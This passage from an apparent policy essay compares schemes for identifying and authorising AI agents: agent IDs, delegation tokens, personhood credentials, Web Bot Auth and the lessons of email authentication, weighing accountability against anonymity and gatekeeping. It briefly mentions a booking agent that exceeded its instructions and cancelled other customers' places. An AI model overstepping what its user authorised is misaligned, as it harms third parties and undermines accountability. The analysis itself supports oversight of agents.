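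*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each running copy of an AI system. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for a service to check what a user has authorised an agent to do. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove that a real person is present without revealing who it is.

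| Proposal | What a service learns | Who issues it | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID for an AI system | Which running system it is, with information such as safety certifications and whom to contact | The company that deploys the system | The company withdraws the ID or stops the system |
| Authenticated delegation | Who the user is, which agent is acting and what it may do | A login provider identifies the user, an agent provider describes the agent, and the user signs the delegation | The delegation expires or the user withdraws it |
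| Personhood credential | That a pseudonym belongs to a real person | A government or another trusted institution, with one credential per person | The credential expires or its issuer withdraws it |

Chan and colleagues compare their IDs to aircraft identification, where an investigator needs to know which Boeing 747 was involved as well as what a Boeing 747 is. They consider IDs most warranted when a system can greatly affect the world, for instance by making payments or contacting real people. A single chat session could have its own ID, which would help a vendor find the right records much faster than searching its logs for a planted marker. But the ID would not name the user unless the vendor linked it to an account and agreed to disclose that link.

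The delegation scheme extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols often used to let people log in to one website with an account from another. A user logs in and receives a token that establishes their identity, and the agent has its own token. The user then signs a third token that links the two and sets limits, such as allowing the agent to book a table but not to pay more than a certain deposit. A service can check these tokens before it acts and keep them as evidence of who authorised the agent.

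Delegated authority would help with an agent that exceeds its instructions, provided the service enforces the limits. In the gym case, a token might have allowed the agent to change only its own user's bookings. But the gym's system did not check whether customers were cancelling their own places, so it would have needed repair anyway. Delegation also covers only the user's consent, not the target's, so someone can give an agent valid permission to book a table and then supply a stranger's email address.

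Personhood credentials are closer to the anonymous quotas described earlier. Each person can get only one credential from a given issuer and appears to each website under a different pseudonym. Websites and the issuer should not be able to connect those pseudonyms, even if they compare records. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use a credential to show that an agent acts for a real person. A website could then block a banned user who returned with the same credential, but it could not tell other websites whom to ban or give the target of the abuse the user's name.

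In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposed a project on agents used within organisations. NIST invited comments on what information an agent's identity should include, whether it should last for one task or longer, and how organisations should issue and revoke keys. It referred to existing standards such as OAuth and did not propose a new credential. Identifying these agents is easier than identifying an unknown agent on a public booking form, because an employer already knows who its staff are and can close their accounts.

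### What happened with email

Email went through a similar change. Its original design let anyone put any sender's address on a message. Three standards now make the sender's domain, the part of an address after the @ sign, much harder to forge:

- **SPF** lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** has the sending system sign each message. The recipient's mail provider looks up the public key through the domain name system and checks the signature, much as a website would under Web Bot Auth.
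- **DMARC** requires at least one of those checks to pass for the domain that the reader sees as the sender. It also lets the domain's owner ask mail providers to quarantine or reject messages that fail.

Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have required companies that send bulk mail to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank's domain, and it lets a mail provider judge a domain by its past behaviour even if the domain moves to new servers. A spammer can still register a domain and set up all three correctly.

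Email authentication did not prevent the Zendesk floods, because the notices came from the companies named in them. The checks correctly confirmed this but gave no information about the stranger who had filled in the form. When a legitimate service sends unwanted mail on someone else's behalf, authentication can help that mail reach the inbox.

Web Bot Auth would identify the software one step earlier, when it submits the form, so the help desk would know which company's agent had made the request. That is an improvement, but if a platform signs requests for 70,000 agents, a valid signature would not identify the abusive user, just as the companies' domains did not identify whoever was behind the Zendesk floods.

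In 2016 Spamhaus could put pressure on the companies that had sent the confirmation emails because it knew which networks were theirs. Websites could use verified domains in a similar way, by refusing an agent company's signed requests until it dealt with a user who was causing harm. The signature would identify the company, but a remedy would still depend on the company keeping records and answering complaints.

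### Operators who choose not to sign

Because Web Bot Auth is voluntary, it cannot identify a harasser who chooses not to sign requests. Its working group's charter also excludes ways of detecting bots that do not take part, so the scheme offers no direct defence against them.

Supporters could answer that as more honest agents sign their requests, websites can be stricter with unsigned visitors, but those visitors include people using ordinary browsers. A help desk could ask them to verify their email address, but Zendesk's customers disliked that step, and most of the extra work would fall on people who had done nothing wrong.

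Many of the documented cases did not involve a malicious operator. AI Village named itself in its email to Pike and changed its agents' instructions after the complaints, and MJ Rathbun's operator eventually came forward. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since publicity affected both, but they are consistent with the view that identification helps most when the operator is willing to fix the problem.

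Some defences do not require identification. Nottingham notes that a website can limit excessive traffic by looking at behaviour, without knowing which bot is responsible or even whether it is a bot. A help desk platform can likewise limit automatic messages to each recipient without identifying who triggered them. Such a limit would work against signed agents, unsigned agents and human harassers.

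### Who decides which agents get in

Signatures could give more power to the companies that decide which signers to trust. The working group's *DRAFT Charter* said that its design should not create any new "choke points" around the identity of these programs. The approved charter is milder, committing the group to consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

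The protocol requires no central authority, since anyone with a website can publish keys. But a website operator who doesn't recognize a signer may want someone else's opinion. Cloudflare's *Bot Traffic Worldwide* says the company manually approves the services on its list of verified bots. Cloudflare handles traffic for a large part of the web, and one of its engineers co-wrote the draft standard. An agent missing from such a list could have trouble reaching many websites at once, though this does not mean Cloudflare has misused its position.

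Nottingham records the fear that all bots might eventually have to authenticate, which would make it harder to introduce new ones and favour large companies. Others worry that websites will block accessibility tools, or agents that people use to read content the way they prefer. But signatures could also help small developers, who would no longer need their own stable network addresses to build a reputation. A website could also block a badly behaved bot without blocking others that share its address.

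Both effects are plausible, and both have occurred with email. Anyone can still set up a mail server and authenticate its messages, but a few large mailbox providers set rules that affect nearly every business that sends bulk mail.

The companies that check signatures can reduce this danger by letting each website decide how to treat verified bots. Akamai lets its customers allow, challenge, delay or block them. This spreads the power more widely, though many customers will probably keep the default setting.

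Pattison and colleagues would also limit how websites restrict agents. They argue that a restriction should address a concrete risk, use the least restrictive method that works, and do more good than harm. Websites would have to disclose which agents they block and why, and could not use security as a pretext for favouring their own agents. Under this test, a restaurant could reasonably require a signature before an agent submits a form that emails someone, but would have a much weaker case for requiring one from an agent that only reads the menu.

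### What happens to anonymity

People can often use websites without giving their names, and they would lose that anonymity if they had to identify themselves whenever they used an agent. Someone looking for a refuge from an abusive partner has good reason not to leave a signed record of each website their agent visits.

Web Bot Auth avoids part of this problem by identifying the software's provider. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to one person could let websites track that person, and prefer keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service. This gives less protection to people who run their own agents than to customers of a large company, a million of whom may share one key directory. A hobbyist's directory may have only one user and sit on a domain named after the hobbyist.

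Pattison and colleagues generally want agents to identify the people who authorised them, but make an exception for services that people can use anonymously. On those services, an agent would by default prove that somebody had authorised it without saying who. The website could distinguish the agent from an unauthorised bot, but after a complaint the website would have no name to give the target of the harassment.

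A workable compromise would let the website know which company provides the agent, while only that company would know the user's account. After a complaint, the website could send the company the signed request, and the company could find the session, stop the agent and contact its user. In a serious case, a court could order the company to disclose the user's name. This would be faster than searching several vendors' logs, and it would not reveal every customer's identity to every restaurant. It would work poorly when the agent's operator was also its provider, because complaints would go only to the person causing the trouble.

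The target would still see none of this information. Confirmations from 300 restaurants would arrive as 300 ordinary emails, even if every booking request had a valid signature from the same company. Neither Web Bot Auth nor the proposed agent card requires a service to pass on the signer's identity. Restaurants could add it to the email headers of their confirmations, much as Levine proposed for mail triggered by web forms. The target's mail provider could then see that one company's agents had caused all 300 messages, and would know where to complain.
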